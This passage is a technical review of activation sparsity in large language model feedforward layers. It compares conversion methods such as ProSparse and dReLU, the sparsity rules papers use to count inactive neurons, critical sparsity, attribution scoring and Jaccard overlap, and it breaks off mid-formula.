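ProSparse reaches that level in three steps. Song, Han and colleagues first replace SiLU with ReLU and continue training. They then add a penalty to the training loss, equal to a factor λ times the sum of the absolute products in every layer. Finally, they raise ReLU's cutoff from zero to a small positive threshold t. Values below t become zero. The rest pass through unchanged, unlike in shifted ReLU.

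The penalty works because equal reductions in magnitude lower it equally. With ReLU, the products of the active neurons on token A are 3, −2, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering one of the small products from 0.1 to zero reduces the penalty as much as lowering neuron 1's product from 3 to 2.9, but probably harms the model's predictions much less. Small products therefore tend to vanish first. A model could also reduce the penalty without creating any zeros, by shrinking its up weights and lengthening its write vectors to match.

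Applying a strong penalty all at once could damage the model, so Song, Han and colleagues keep λ small and constant at first, then raise it in stages along smooth curves. They choose the peak values partly to reach a target sparsity, so the final sparsity depends on their settings as well as the model.

In earlier work, replacing Llama 2 7B's activation function with ReLU made 67.0% of activations zero. ProSparse reached 88.1% after applying a sparsity penalty and 89.3% after also raising the activation threshold, so nearly all of the gain came from the penalty.

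Song, Xie and colleagues took a different approach in *Turbo Sparse*. They noticed that swapping the gate's activation function leaves the distribution of up values unchanged, with many of them still negative. Their function, dReLU, applies ReLU to both readings:

product = max(0, gate pre-activation) × max(0, up value)

A neuron is now active only if its gate and up values are both positive. If 33% of gate values are positive and up values are positive half the time, independently of the gate, about 83% of the products would be zero before any retraining.

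On token A of the eight-neuron example, dReLU keeps neurons 1, 3 and 4. It removes neuron 5, and also neuron 2, because neuron 2's up value is −1. On token B it removes neuron 2 again, even though that neuron contributes more than all the others together. In the original SwiGLU layer, reversing the signs of both a neuron's up weights and its write vector does not change the layer's output. Doing this to neuron 2 before conversion would make dReLU keep it on both tokens. Two models that compute the same function can therefore differ immediately after conversion.

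After conversion to dReLU, a neuron can add its write vector but not subtract it. A neuron that did both under SwiGLU, depending on the context, loses one of these functions, and other neurons must perform it if the model still needs it.

These restrictions do little harm to a model that has them from the start. Song, Xie and colleagues trained two models of 300 million parameters from scratch, one with dReLU and one with SwiGLU, on 5 billion tokens each. The two models had almost identical perplexities on a Wikipedia test set. The researchers then kept only the products with the largest absolute values for each token and set the rest to zero.

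| Share of products removed | Perplexity with dReLU | Perplexity with SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.45 | 28.48 |
| 50% | 28.45 | 28.62 |
| 80% | 28.45 | 36.28 |
| 85% | 28.65 | 48.55 |
| 90% | 29.19 | 112.36 |

The dReLU column doesn't change up to 80%, presumably because nearly all the products top-k removed were already zero. In the SwiGLU model, every product removed was nonzero, yet removing half of the products raised perplexity by only 0.5%. The collapse at 90% shows that this SwiGLU model depends on many more of its neurons than the dReLU model does. However, both models are very small, and larger SwiGLU models usually tolerate more sparsity.

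Song, Xie and colleagues then converted Mistral 7B and Mixtral 47B and trained them on 150 billion tokens. Mixtral is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits each feedforward layer into eight blocks, or experts, and uses two of them on each token. After conversion, about 85% of the neurons in each selected expert were zero. With 15% of the neurons active in two of the eight experts, about 4% of the layer's neurons contribute on a given token. Sparsity in such a model can mean the share of inactive neurons in the selected experts, here about 85%, or in the whole layer, here about 96%.

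The table compares the converted models with their originals. The scores come from different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Original model | Conversion | Exact zeros | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Plain swap | 94% | 66.8 | 65.2 |
| Llama 7B | Plain swap | 62% | 68.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Plain swap | 67% | 38.0 | 37.6 |
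| Llama 2 7B | ProSparse | 89% | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | Plain swap | 72% | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | ProSparse | 89% | 44.1 | 44.9 |
| MiniCPM-1B | ProSparse | 88% | 44.4 | 44.7 |
| Mistral 7B | dReLU | 90% | 61.6 | 63.7 |
| Mixtral 47B | dReLU | 85% | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The sparsest Llama 2 and Mistral models did better than their originals, but ReLU is unlikely to be the reason. ProSparse's training data included instructions with answers. The dReLU models had further training on high-quality mathematics problems, and Mistral's score on school mathematics rose from 40.2% to 50.8%. A fair test of the conversion would also give the original SwiGLU models the same extra training, and none of these comparisons includes SwiGLU models trained that way.

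A converted model can also have nearly the same average score as the original but quite different scores on individual tasks. The plain swap in Llama 2 7B lowered the average by only 0.3 points, but the score on school mathematics fell from 13.0% to 5.8% and the score on reading comprehension rose from 61.9% to 70.5%. ProSparse lowered the same model's score on common sense from 69.6% to 66.3% and raised its score on writing code from 16.4% to 19.4%.

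### Mixing SiLU and ReLU during training

All of these conversions begin with a trained model. Lomeli and colleagues instead tried preparing a model for ReLU during training. For each negative input, their *stochastic activation* uses SiLU with probability p and ReLU otherwise. Positive inputs go through a fixed function. The model uses only ReLU for the last 5% of training steps.

On token A, with p at 0.3, neuron 5 would have a product of −0.81 on about three passes out of ten and zero on the others. The model learns to work without the missing output, but the neuron still receives a gradient on some passes and can keep learning. Lomeli and colleagues also tried using z with probability σ(z) and zero otherwise, which gives SiLU on average, but this did not work well in their early tests. Hendrycks and Gimpel derived GELU from a similar random mask.

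The table gives the share of zeros at 1.5 billion parameters and, where the paper lists it, the validation loss at both model sizes. For comparison, the models that used SiLU throughout had losses of 2.122 and 1.974.

| Training before the last 5% of steps | Exact zeros with ReLU | Loss, 1.5 billion | Loss, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 79.9% | – | – |
| Mixed, p = 0.7 | 84.6% | – | – |
| Mixed, p = 0.5 | 86.5% | 2.144 | 1.994 |
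| Mixed, p = 0.3 | 88.5% | 2.138 | 1.992 |
| ReLU | 94.8% | 2.161 | 2.043 |

Using ReLU earlier and more often produced more zeros. Mixed training also gave lower loss than training with ReLU throughout, and closed most of the gap to SiLU at 3 billion parameters. Switching from SiLU to ReLU late in training, without mixing them earlier, did not produce a competitive model. The final ReLU-only period also matters. Without it, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with p = 0.5 had a loss of 2.530 when run with ReLU.

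The 94.8% figure includes many dead neurons, which Lomeli and colleagues say disappear when the model trains with SiLU first. If 40% of the neurons were dead, for example, the 5.2% that are active would all be among the remaining 60%, so 8.7% of the live neurons would be active on an average token. Their sparsity would be 91.3%, much closer to the 88.5% from mixed training. Ranking models by zeros alone doesn't distinguish a model that activates fewer of its live neurons per token from one that has more dead neurons.

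Two further models were trained with SiLU on only one side of zero. One used SiLU for negative inputs and passed positive inputs through unchanged. Its loss at 1.5 billion parameters was 2.124, almost the same as with SiLU throughout. The other used ReLU for negative inputs and SiLU for positive ones, and its loss was 2.151, closer to ReLU's 2.161. Nearly all of SiLU's benefit therefore came from the negative side, which a conversion to ReLU removes. This fits Kong and colleagues' finding that changing the positive side of SiLU made little difference in trained models. However, the benefit may not come from the negative outputs themselves, since SiLU also has a gradient for negative inputs, where ReLU's gradient is zero.

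### Magnitude cutoffs in ReLU models

A ReLU model's zeros are unambiguous, but some of its nonzero neurons may also be negligible. On token A with ReLU, four neurons are exactly zero, so sparsity is 50%. Neurons 3 and 4 each have a product of only 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.5 on the output norm, they would also count as inactive, raising sparsity to 75% at a CETT of 0.04.

Zhang and colleagues found the same in real ReLU models, where a cutoff on output norm gave significantly more sparsity than counting zeros, though they don't give the percentages side by side. ProSparse raises its threshold to take advantage of this. An engineer who wants exactly the same output can still count a neuron as active whenever its activation isn't zero, but identifying the neurons that contribute appreciably requires choosing a cutoff, as with SiLU.

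A cutoff also makes it possible to compare ReLU and SwiGLU by the same rule, as Zhang and colleagues did with their four 1.3-billion-parameter models. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens and adjusted the number of neurons to keep the total parameter count equal.

| Activation | Layer type | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Gated | 5,376 | 50.5% |
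| ReGLU | Gated | 5,376 | 50.4% |
| Squared ReLU | Plain | 8,192 | 50.5% |
| ReLU | Plain | 8,192 | 48.9% |

A sparsity of 95% leaves about 269 active neurons in the gated layers and 410 in the plain ones. A gated neuron has three weight vectors and a plain neuron two, so the number of active weights is nearly the same. The percentages are therefore reasonable for comparing computation between these models, but not for comparing the number of active neurons.

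At the same sparsity, SwiGLU had a higher CETT than the three ReLU variants. Squared ReLU usually had the lowest. At 95% sparsity, its CETT was 0.2, nearly half that of ReLU and ReGLU. At nearly 90% sparsity, the squared ReLU model lost less than 0.1% of its performance.

ReLU and squared ReLU output zero for the same pre-activations, but squaring increases the ratio between large and small outputs. Pre-activations of 0.2 and 3 become 0.04 and 9, so the larger output goes from 15 times the smaller one to 225 times. A cutoff can therefore remove more small outputs for the same error. Counting zeros would not show this advantage unless training with squared ReLU also pushed more pre-activations below zero.

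These results make ReLU variants attractive for sparse computation, and SwiGLU was only negligibly more accurate than ReGLU and squared ReLU. But the results come from models trained separately from scratch, so they don't show how many neurons a given SwiGLU model would use after conversion, or which ones.

### Whether neurons keep their roles

Some evidence suggests that simply replacing a model's activation function with ReLU changes the model only modestly. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained converted models on 3% to 5% as many tokens as the original training used, the models quickly recovered most of their accuracy, and the distribution of pre-activations stayed nearly the same. When they trained models from scratch with different activation functions, the distributions started out identical and gradually diverged. A converted model therefore seems to keep features of the original that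 a ReLU model trained from scratch wouldn't have. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the stable distribution may mean the network's behavior doesn't change.

A stable distribution is weak evidence about individual neurons. If neurons 1 and 5 exchanged their gate pre-activations on token A, the layer would still have the same eight values, four of them positive, but the active set would change from {1, 2, 3, 4} to {2, 3, 4, 5}. Such exchanges could happen across a whole text without changing the histogram or the average sparsity.

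The way ReLU networks learn also makes some change likely. Neuron 5's gate is negative on token A, so its gate value is zero, and the gradient for its gate weights, up weights and write vector is zero too. Training on token A therefore can't directly restore the neuron's lost output. Any repair has to come from neurons 1 to 4, from other parts of the model, or from tokens on which neuron 5's gate is positive. If the lost output mattered, as it did in the neurons that Kong and colleagues studied, the retrained model probably produces the same effect in a different way.

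Methods that push for more zeros must change which neurons are active. In Llama 2 7B, about 33% of neurons are active on an average token after a plain swap to ReLU, and 11% after ProSparse. At least roughly two thirds of the neurons active after the plain swap must therefore be inactive after ProSparse. Llama 2 could learn to work with 11% of its neurons active when trained under a penalty, but this doesn't mean that the original model needed only 11% of them.

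Conversion can change how sparsity depends on a model's size. Zhang and colleagues converted Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to ReGLU, using about 5 billion tokens for each. Size had made little difference to the relation between sparsity and CETT in the original SwiGLU models, but after conversion, larger models were sparser at the same CETT. Part of this trend might change with more data, because the 70-billion-parameter model also lost about 6 points of average accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to too little training.

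Following individual neurons through a conversion would test more directly whether they keep their roles. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare distributions for each layer, as do Song, Xie and colleagues, but neither group reports such a test. It would be fairly simple because each neuron keeps its position in the converted model, whereas neurons in two separately trained models have no natural pairing. Researchers could run both versions on the same text and compare the tokens on which each neuron is active, its effect on the output, and the harm from removing it. They would also need a copy of the original that had the same extra training but kept SiLU, because the new data could also change neurons' roles.

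## How much sparsity each rule reports, and whether the inactive neurons matter

Published figures for the share of inactive neurons in Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 28% to 75%. Some researchers count the neurons that fail a test, some remove neurons until accuracy falls, and some fix the share in advance and measure how much the model's performance drops. Three recent papers use the third method. *Prox* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) compares several sites on ten models. *SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, 2026) removes a fixed share of neurons on every token, with and without further training. *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (Song, Yin et al., 2026) ranks neurons by their estimated effect on the model's next token.

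| Model | Site | Cutoff | Inactive | Test and result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gate value | Zero | 75% | Count only | DLN paper |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Product | Zero | 50% | Count only | DLN paper |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gate value | Top-p, keeping 99% of accuracy | 28% | Nine tasks | Szatkowski and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Product | Top-p, keeping 99% of accuracy | 52% | Nine tasks | Szatkowski and colleagues |
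| Llama 3.1 8B | Gate value | Largest 25% | 75% | Eight tasks, 67.7% to 51.0% | Yin and Li |
| Llama 3 8B | Gate value | Fixed, for a target share | 60% | Six tasks, 70.1 to 65.9 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | Up value | Fixed, for a target share | 60% | Six tasks, 70.1 to 68.7 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | Estimated product | Fixed, for a target share | 70% | Six tasks, 70.1 to 70.1 | Liu, Chen and colleagues |
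| Llama 3 8B | Attribution score | Highest 40% | 60% | Answers to questions, 26.5 to 21.7 BLEU | Song, Yin and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Gate value | 50th percentile | 50% | Eight tasks, 65.9% to 64.3% | Lee and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | Output norm | CETT of 0.2 | About 70% | Six tasks, about 1% lower | Zhang and colleagues |

BLEU measures how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer. The attribution row includes attention heads, which move information between tokens, as well as neurons.

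The gate-sign rule labels 75% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B inactive, but removing more than 28% of the neurons, starting with those with the smallest gate magnitudes, makes the model lose more than 1% of its accuracy. When Yin and Li removed the 75% with the smallest gate magnitudes, average accuracy fell by almost 17 percentage points, though these are not exactly the same neurons that the gate-sign rule labels inactive. The number of negative gates is therefore a poor estimate of how many neurons can be removed without much loss of accuracy.

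Similar percentages can also describe different neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the product is negative about half the time, and the model can do without about half its neurons when top-p ranks them by the product's magnitude. The sign test ignores magnitude, so the similarity between the two figures, 50% and 52%, is a coincidence.

Some papers use "sparsity" to mean the share of computation saved. Selecting neurons by gate value saves work in only two of the layer's three weight matrices, so Liu, Chen and colleagues report 60% inactive neurons as 40% sparsity, and 75% as 50%. The table above converts their figures back to shares of neurons.

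Their own method, Prox, first estimates the products cheaply from rounded weights and part of the input, then computes only the selected neurons exactly. If s₁ is the share of input entries it ignores and s₂ the share of neurons it skips, the reported sparsity is

s₂ − 2(1 − s₁)/9

Under the paper's rule for dividing the work, reported sparsities of 50% and 60% both correspond to 70% inactive neurons. The estimate of which neurons are inactive uses 90% of the input entries at 50% sparsity and 45% at 60% sparsity. Llama 3 8B scored 70.1 with the first estimate and 67.2 with the second. The same number of inactive neurons can therefore do different amounts of harm, depending on how well the rule chooses them.

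### Critical sparsity

Szatkowski and colleagues propose *critical sparsity* as a check on whether the neurons that a rule calls inactive are dispensable. It is the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. To measure it, they:

1. Choose a site, such as the gate value or the product.
2. Apply top-p with the same p in every feedforward layer, and set the values it rejects to zero.
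3. Record the average sparsity and the accuracy on nine tasks.
4. Repeat with other values of p, and keep the highest sparsity that meets the 99% limit.

The tasks cover common sense, science, reading comprehension, trivia and predicting the last word of a passage. The models receive no worked examples and no further training. The table lists critical sparsity for some of the pretrained models.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Product | Gate value | Up value |
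|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 22.8% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 42.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 25.5% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 39.6% | 43.5% |
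| Qwen2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 37.3% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 40.2% | 52.5% |

Critical sparsity is usually at least 20 percentage points higher at the product than at the gate value. It is also higher at the up value than at the gate value in most models, but lower in Gemma 3 27B.

Critical sparsity generally rises with model size, most clearly in Gemma, but so does the number of neurons the model needs. At the product, Gemma 3 1B needs about 3,400 neurons per layer on an average token, while Gemma 3 27B needs about 5,600, which is a smaller share of its much wider layers.

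The trend is less regular in Qwen2.5, where the 3-billion-parameter model has a higher value than the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the widths and depths of Qwen models don't grow in proportion. Noise may also contribute, because the 1% loss limit is only 0.7 percentage points for a model with 70% accuracy. In the Prox experiments, Llama 3 8B scored 69.7 with about 62% of its neurons inactive and 70.1 with 70% inactive, so a difference of half a point may mean little.

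Further training to follow instructions raised critical sparsity at the product from 51.9% to 62.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 74.1% to 84.1% in Gemma 3 27B, but lowered it in four of the six Qwen models. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it fell from 71.2% to 59.8%. A pretrained model's critical sparsity is therefore not a reliable estimate for its chat version.

Critical sparsity also varies greatly between tasks. LLaDA-8B has the same architecture as Llama 3 8B but generates text by filling in masked words over several passes. Its critical sparsity at the product is 50.8% on WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, and 83.3% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, so at 70% sparsity it would pass on PIQA but fail on WinoGrande.

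Szatkowski and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, because a method that adjusts the cutoff for each layer might remove more neurons at the same accuracy. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) tested gate thresholds and found that similar sparsity distorted the output of some layers more than others. Choosing each layer's cutoff based on its sensitivity could therefore remove more neurons from the less sensitive layers.

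### The disagreement over small magnitudes

Zhang and colleagues could remove about 70% of LLaMA-2 7B's neurons with little loss in performance, but Song, Yin and colleagues conclude that selection by magnitude can achieve only very low sparsity in recent models. In their test on PIQA, both Llama 3 8B and Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with plain GELU layers, lost much of their accuracy when fewer than 20% of neurons were inactive. OPT-6.7B, an older ReLU model, lost less than 5% with over 60% inactive.

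The difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 may explain part of the gap. A 1% loss corresponds to about 70% sparsity in the LLaMA-2 study and 52% in Llama 3.1 8B, though the tasks and rules also differ. But an abrupt failure below 20% sparsity is hard to attribute to the model, because 52% is far above 20% and the Prox result shows no loss in Llama 3 8B at 70%.

PIQA doesn't explain it either, because it is one of the tasks less affected by sparsity. TEAL lowered Llama 3 8B's PIQA accuracy by less than 2 percentage points at 50% sparsity across the whole model.

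The choice of where to measure activity matters more. Song, Yin and colleagues record the output of the activation function, which in Llama is the gate value, whereas Zhang and colleagues use the norm of the neuron's full output. Selecting by gate value can remove neurons like neuron 5 on token A of the eight-neuron example. This would explain a lower limit, but probably not one below 20%.

Yin and Li come close to repeating the disputed test. They used Llama 3.1 8B, ranked neurons by the magnitude of the gate value, removed the same share from every layer, and included PIQA among their benchmarks. Accuracy on PIQA, where guessing would score 50%, fell from 81.1% to 72.0% with 75% of neurons removed, and to 62.1% with 85% removed. These losses are large, but the sparsity was at least four times that of the disputed test. The result also rules out removing the same share from every layer as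 the main explanation.

The remaining difference in design is that Song, Yin and colleagues also remove attention heads in their main experiments, at the same percentage as feedforward neurons. Phi-2 has 32 heads and 10,240 feedforward neurons per layer, so each head is a much larger unit. In describing the PIQA test, they don't specify whether they removed heads. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, they removed heads and neurons from Phi-2 separately. Removing the smallest 20% of feedforward neurons lowered its BLEU score from 33.9 to 24.3, and removing 20% of attention heads lowered it to 21.2. Removing heads may have added to the damage on PIQA, but the loss on TruthfulQA from removing feedforward neurons alone still needs explaining.

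Their other results suggest a problem with the magnitude test itself. The table shows BLEU scores on TruthfulQA when they removed the units, including attention heads, with the smallest magnitudes.

| Share removed | Llama 3 8B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.5 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| 20% | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| 30% | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| 40% | 15.8 | 24.9 |
| 50% | 13.6 | 25.3 |

Phi-2's score drops when the smallest 10% of units are removed, but doesn't drop further when another 40% are removed. Llama 3 8B scores higher with 30% removed than with 10%. If the rule ranked units by absolute size, removing the first 10% should do the least harm. The masking procedure may have lowered the scores, or the program may have ranked signed values. Signed ranking would remove gate values near −0.28 first, even though many others are closer to zero. Neither explanation is established. The PIQA test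 was a separate experiment.

The evidence therefore supports a limit of roughly half the neurons in Llama 3 8B much better than one below 20%, when the rule uses the product and the test is mostly multiple choice. It's less clear whether the limit is nearer 50% or 70%. In the Prox study, removing 70% of neurons by their exact products raised perplexity by less than 3% in most models, but perplexity and accuracy don't always get worse together.

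### Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

A neuron with a small output can still matter if later layers respond strongly to it. Song, Yin and colleagues try to account for this with *attribution*, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to a chosen output of the whole model. Their output is the log probability of the next token that the model generates. If x is a neuron's activation and F is this log probability, the basic score is

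attribution = x × ∂F/∂x

The gradient ∂F/∂x is the rate at which F changes with x. Multiplying it by x estimates how much F would fall if the neuron's activation were zero. The estimate would be exact if F changed at a constant rate. *Integrated gradients* takes more computation because it averages the gradient over many steps between zero and x.

In a gated layer, this score is the same whether x is the gate value or the product of the gate and up values. The gradient for the gate value is the up value times the gradient for the product, so both scores include the up value. Unlike magnitude rules, attribution therefore doesn't require choosing between the two.

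Suppose that, on token A of the eight-neuron example, the gradients from later layers are those in the table, and zero for the other four neurons. The last column uses a correction that Song, Yin and colleagues add to the basic score.

| Neuron | Product | Gradient | Attribution | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 | 5.77 |
| 2 | −1.76 | 0.2 | −0.35 | 3.20 |
| 5 | −0.81 | −0.5 | 0.41 | 2.04 |
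| 6 | −0.12 | −4 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

Keeping the top two neurons by attribution would select neurons 5 and 6, while keeping the top two by magnitude would select neurons 1 and 2. Neuron 2 has a negative attribution score because its output makes the chosen token less likely. Removing it should raise the token's log probability by about 0.35.

The correction addresses a problem that arises when a program removes many neurons at once. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 0.8, and F equals their sum, capped at 1. Their sum is 1.6, so a small change in either doesn't affect F, and both have a score of zero. Removing one reduces the sum to 0.8, which raises the other neuron's gradient to 1 and its score to 0.8. A program that calculated both scores beforehand would remove both neurons, and F would fall from 1 to zero.

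Removing a neuron can change the gradients of others in its layer, and both the activations and gradients of neurons in later layers. Recalculating the scores after each removal would avoid outdated values but take too long. Song, Yin and colleagues instead derive an upper bound on the error that one removal causes in a later layer's ranking, and add half of it to each score:

corrected score = x × ∂F/∂x + ½|x| × ‖G‖

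G is the vector of gradients for all neurons in the layer, and ‖G‖ is its length. One half was chosen because the errors measured in Phi-2 clustered near the middle of the possible range.

For a given token and layer, ‖G‖ is the same for every neuron, so the correction is the activation's magnitude times a constant. In the example, the constant is 2.02, and the correction is enough to put the neurons back in order of magnitude. The effect could be stronger in a real layer. If all 10,240 neurons in a Phi-2 layer had gradients of equal size, the correction would be about 50 times as large as the basic score. With a correction that large, the corrected rule would differ from the magnitude rule only for neurons whose activations are nearly equal in magnitude. This would not apply if a few neurons had most of the gradient.

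This makes one reported comparison surprising. With 20% of its feedforward neurons removed, Phi-2 had a BLEU score of 24.3 under the magnitude rule and 37.5 under the corrected rule. Song, Yin and colleagues attribute such gains over the full model to removing neurons with negative scores. But a neuron's corrected score can be negative only if its gradient is more than half of ‖G‖, which is possible for at most three neurons in a layer. The comparison is another reason to doubt how well the magnitude test worked.

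The proof behind the correction also relies on assumptions that modern transformers don't meet. One is that a later layer's output equals its gradient times its input. This holds for ReLU layers without biases, but SiLU at an input of 1 gives 0.73, while its gradient times the input is 0.93. Another is that an earlier layer affects the result only through the later layer, but a transformer's residual connections also carry each layer's output past the layers that follow. The correction may still work as a rule of thumb.

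### The claim of 70% sparsity

Song, Yin and colleagues say their rule allows up to 70% sparsity with less than 5% loss of accuracy. The 5% appears to mean BLEU points, which are hard to interpret when the original scores are low.

| Model | All active | 60% removed | 70% removed | Relative loss at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 33.9 | 28.3 | 26.8 | 21% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 51% |
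| MobiLlama 0.5B | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.5 | 21.7 | 11.8 | 55% |

At 70% sparsity, only MobiLlama loses fewer than 5 BLEU points, and its original score was little more than 5. Llama 3 8B loses 4.9 points at 60% sparsity, or 18% of its score. Under the 99% standard used for critical sparsity, 30% would be the highest tested level at which Llama 3 8B keeps enough of its BLEU score. However, these figures include attention heads and come from a different kind of task.

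The same rule did much worse on translation. Qwen2.5 7B's BLEU score for German to English fell from 48.7 to 40.6 with 10% removed, 28.2 with 20% and 0.2 with 50%. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model's accuracy stayed at 77% with 10% removed but fell to 35% with 50%, close to the rate from guessing among three answers.

BLEU scores may not reflect the damage from removing units. In an example about when to report a missing person, the model with 50% of its units removed scored 6.0 for an answer containing meaningless fragments, while the model with 30% removed scored 4.6 for a fluent answer. In another example, the model with half its units removed produced only a full stop after the answer label.

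Attribution also takes a lot of computation, because the program must run the whole model to find the next token, then work backwards through it to calculate the gradients, before it can skip any neurons. Song, Yin and colleagues therefore propose calculating the scores in advance on sample text and training a small network to predict which neurons to keep. This makes the method practical but adds prediction errors.

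The scores also depend on the chosen output. A neuron that raises the probabilities of "is" and "are" equally may score highly for the next token, but it doesn't help the model choose between them. An analyst studying grammar would do better to use the difference between the two log probabilities as the output, and this neuron's score would then be near zero. A score for the next token also misses information that a neuron stores for use several tokens later.

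### Small and removable

Under magnitude rules, a neuron is inactive if it contributes little to its layer's output, whereas under critical sparsity it is inactive if removing it wouldn't change the model's behavior. On token A, neuron 6 is inactive in the first sense because removing it gives a CETT of only 0.03, compared with 0.83 for neuron 1.

With the gradients above, the effects on the next token are reversed. Removing neuron 1 changes nothing, because the chosen output doesn't depend on it. Removing neuron 6 lowers the chosen token's log probability by 0.48, which multiplies its probability by 0.62. A token at 45% would fall to 28%, and a rival at 40% could overtake it. Real models can also depend on small values. Kong and colleagues found that removing negative gate values from 1% of neurons damaged grammar.

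A neuron's own activation is enough to tell whether it is small, but whether it can be removed depends on which other neurons remain. The program could remove either of the two neurons with activations of 0.8 and lose little, but it could not remove both. Critical sparsity detects this dependence because it tests all the inactive neurons together, though it doesn't show that every neuron outside that set is necessary.

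Whether neurons can be removed also depends on which changes in behavior count. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. If removing neurons makes 60 correct answers wrong and 53 wrong answers correct, the model still answers 693 correctly, or 99% of the original number. The removal would be acceptable under critical sparsity, even though at least 113 answers changed. Higher sparsity can also lengthen answers, as Szatkowski and colleagues observed in a version of Qwen3 4B trained to reason at length. On a general knowledge test, its answers grew longer until some exceeded the length limit and accuracy fell.

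Further training can make neurons removable without making their outputs small. Yin and Li trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 30 billion tokens while keeping only the neurons with the largest gate values. With 75% of neurons removed, average accuracy was 66.0% after this training and 51.0% without it. The original model with all its neurons scored 67.7%. Some of the recovery may come from the new text, since they don't report a model that had the same training with every neuron active.

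Training also changed which site worked best. In Llama 3.2 3B with 75% of neurons removed, accuracy before training was 12.9 percentage points lower when neurons were selected by gate value than by up value. After training, the two were about equal. With 85% removed, selecting by gate value was 1.5 points more accurate after training on 10 billion tokens. A site's performance before training doesn't determine how well the model can learn to use it.

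Yin and Li found that each trained model did best near the sparsity it had during training. Accuracy fell when they made more neurons active, even though the removed neurons could still have large products.

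## How the firing rule changes overlap scores

Researchers who claim that a model reuses neurons usually compare the active sets for two tokens, texts, tasks or languages. They most often measure the overlap with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no neurons. Neurons that are inactive in both cases don't affect it.

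The table gives the Jaccard similarity of tokens A and B in the eight-neuron example under five firing rules.

| Rule | Active on A | Active on B | In both | In at least one | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate above 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Product above 0 | 1, 3, 4, 8 | 1, 3, 7 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Absolute product above 0.5 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Absolute product above 0.1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 1 to 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
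| Top-2 by absolute product | 1, 2 | 2, 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |

The highest score is twice the lowest, although the activations are the same in every row. Changing the rule can alter the set of active neurons more than changing the token does. On token A, five neurons are active under the gate rule or the 0.5 cutoff, but only neurons 1 and 2 are active under both, a Jaccard of 0.40. Under the gate rule alone, the Jaccard between the two tokens is 0.60. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) also uses Jaccard to compare the neurons that two activation measures select, in a search for signs of hallucination in medical language models.

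Some papers divide by the size of one set instead. With the 0.1 cutoff, this *one-sided overlap* is 4/4 for token A, because all its active neurons are also active on token B, and 4/6 for token B. Dividing by the size of the smaller set gives the *overlap coefficient*, which is 1 whenever one set contains the other. *When Stability Fails* (2026), which compares lists of genes, recommends this coefficient for sets of unequal size. Jaccard can't exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's, so sets of 100 and 1,000 neurons can score at most 0.10.

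A one-sided score tends to be higher for texts that activate many neurons. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) takes the neurons associated with a model's training texts and measures what share of them a new text also activates. A text that activated every neuron would score 1 whether or not it was in the training data. The same text would also score 1 against neurons associated with texts outside the training data, so the paper's calculation of this second share helps to expose the problem.

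Under a top-k rule, both sets have k neurons, so the one-sided overlap is the same in both directions. For tokens A and B, this *top-k overlap* is 1/2 and the Jaccard is 1/3. If o is the top-k overlap, the Jaccard is o/(2 − o). Papers that use different measures can therefore report quite different numbers for the same result.

### Overlap expected by chance

Two unrelated sets share more neurons if they are large. Suppose every neuron is active with probability s on each of two tokens, independently. It is active on both with probability s² and on at least one with probability 2s − s², so

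chance Jaccard = s² / (2s − s²) = s / (2 − s)

This formula gives 0.33 when half the neurons are active, 0.053 when 10% are, and 0.005 when 1% are. In Llama-3.1-8B, where about 25% of gate values and 50% of products are positive, it gives 0.14 for the gate rule and 0.33 for the product rule. Switching from the gate rule to the product rule could therefore more than double the overlap between unrelated texts.

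If the two tokens have different activation ratios p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes

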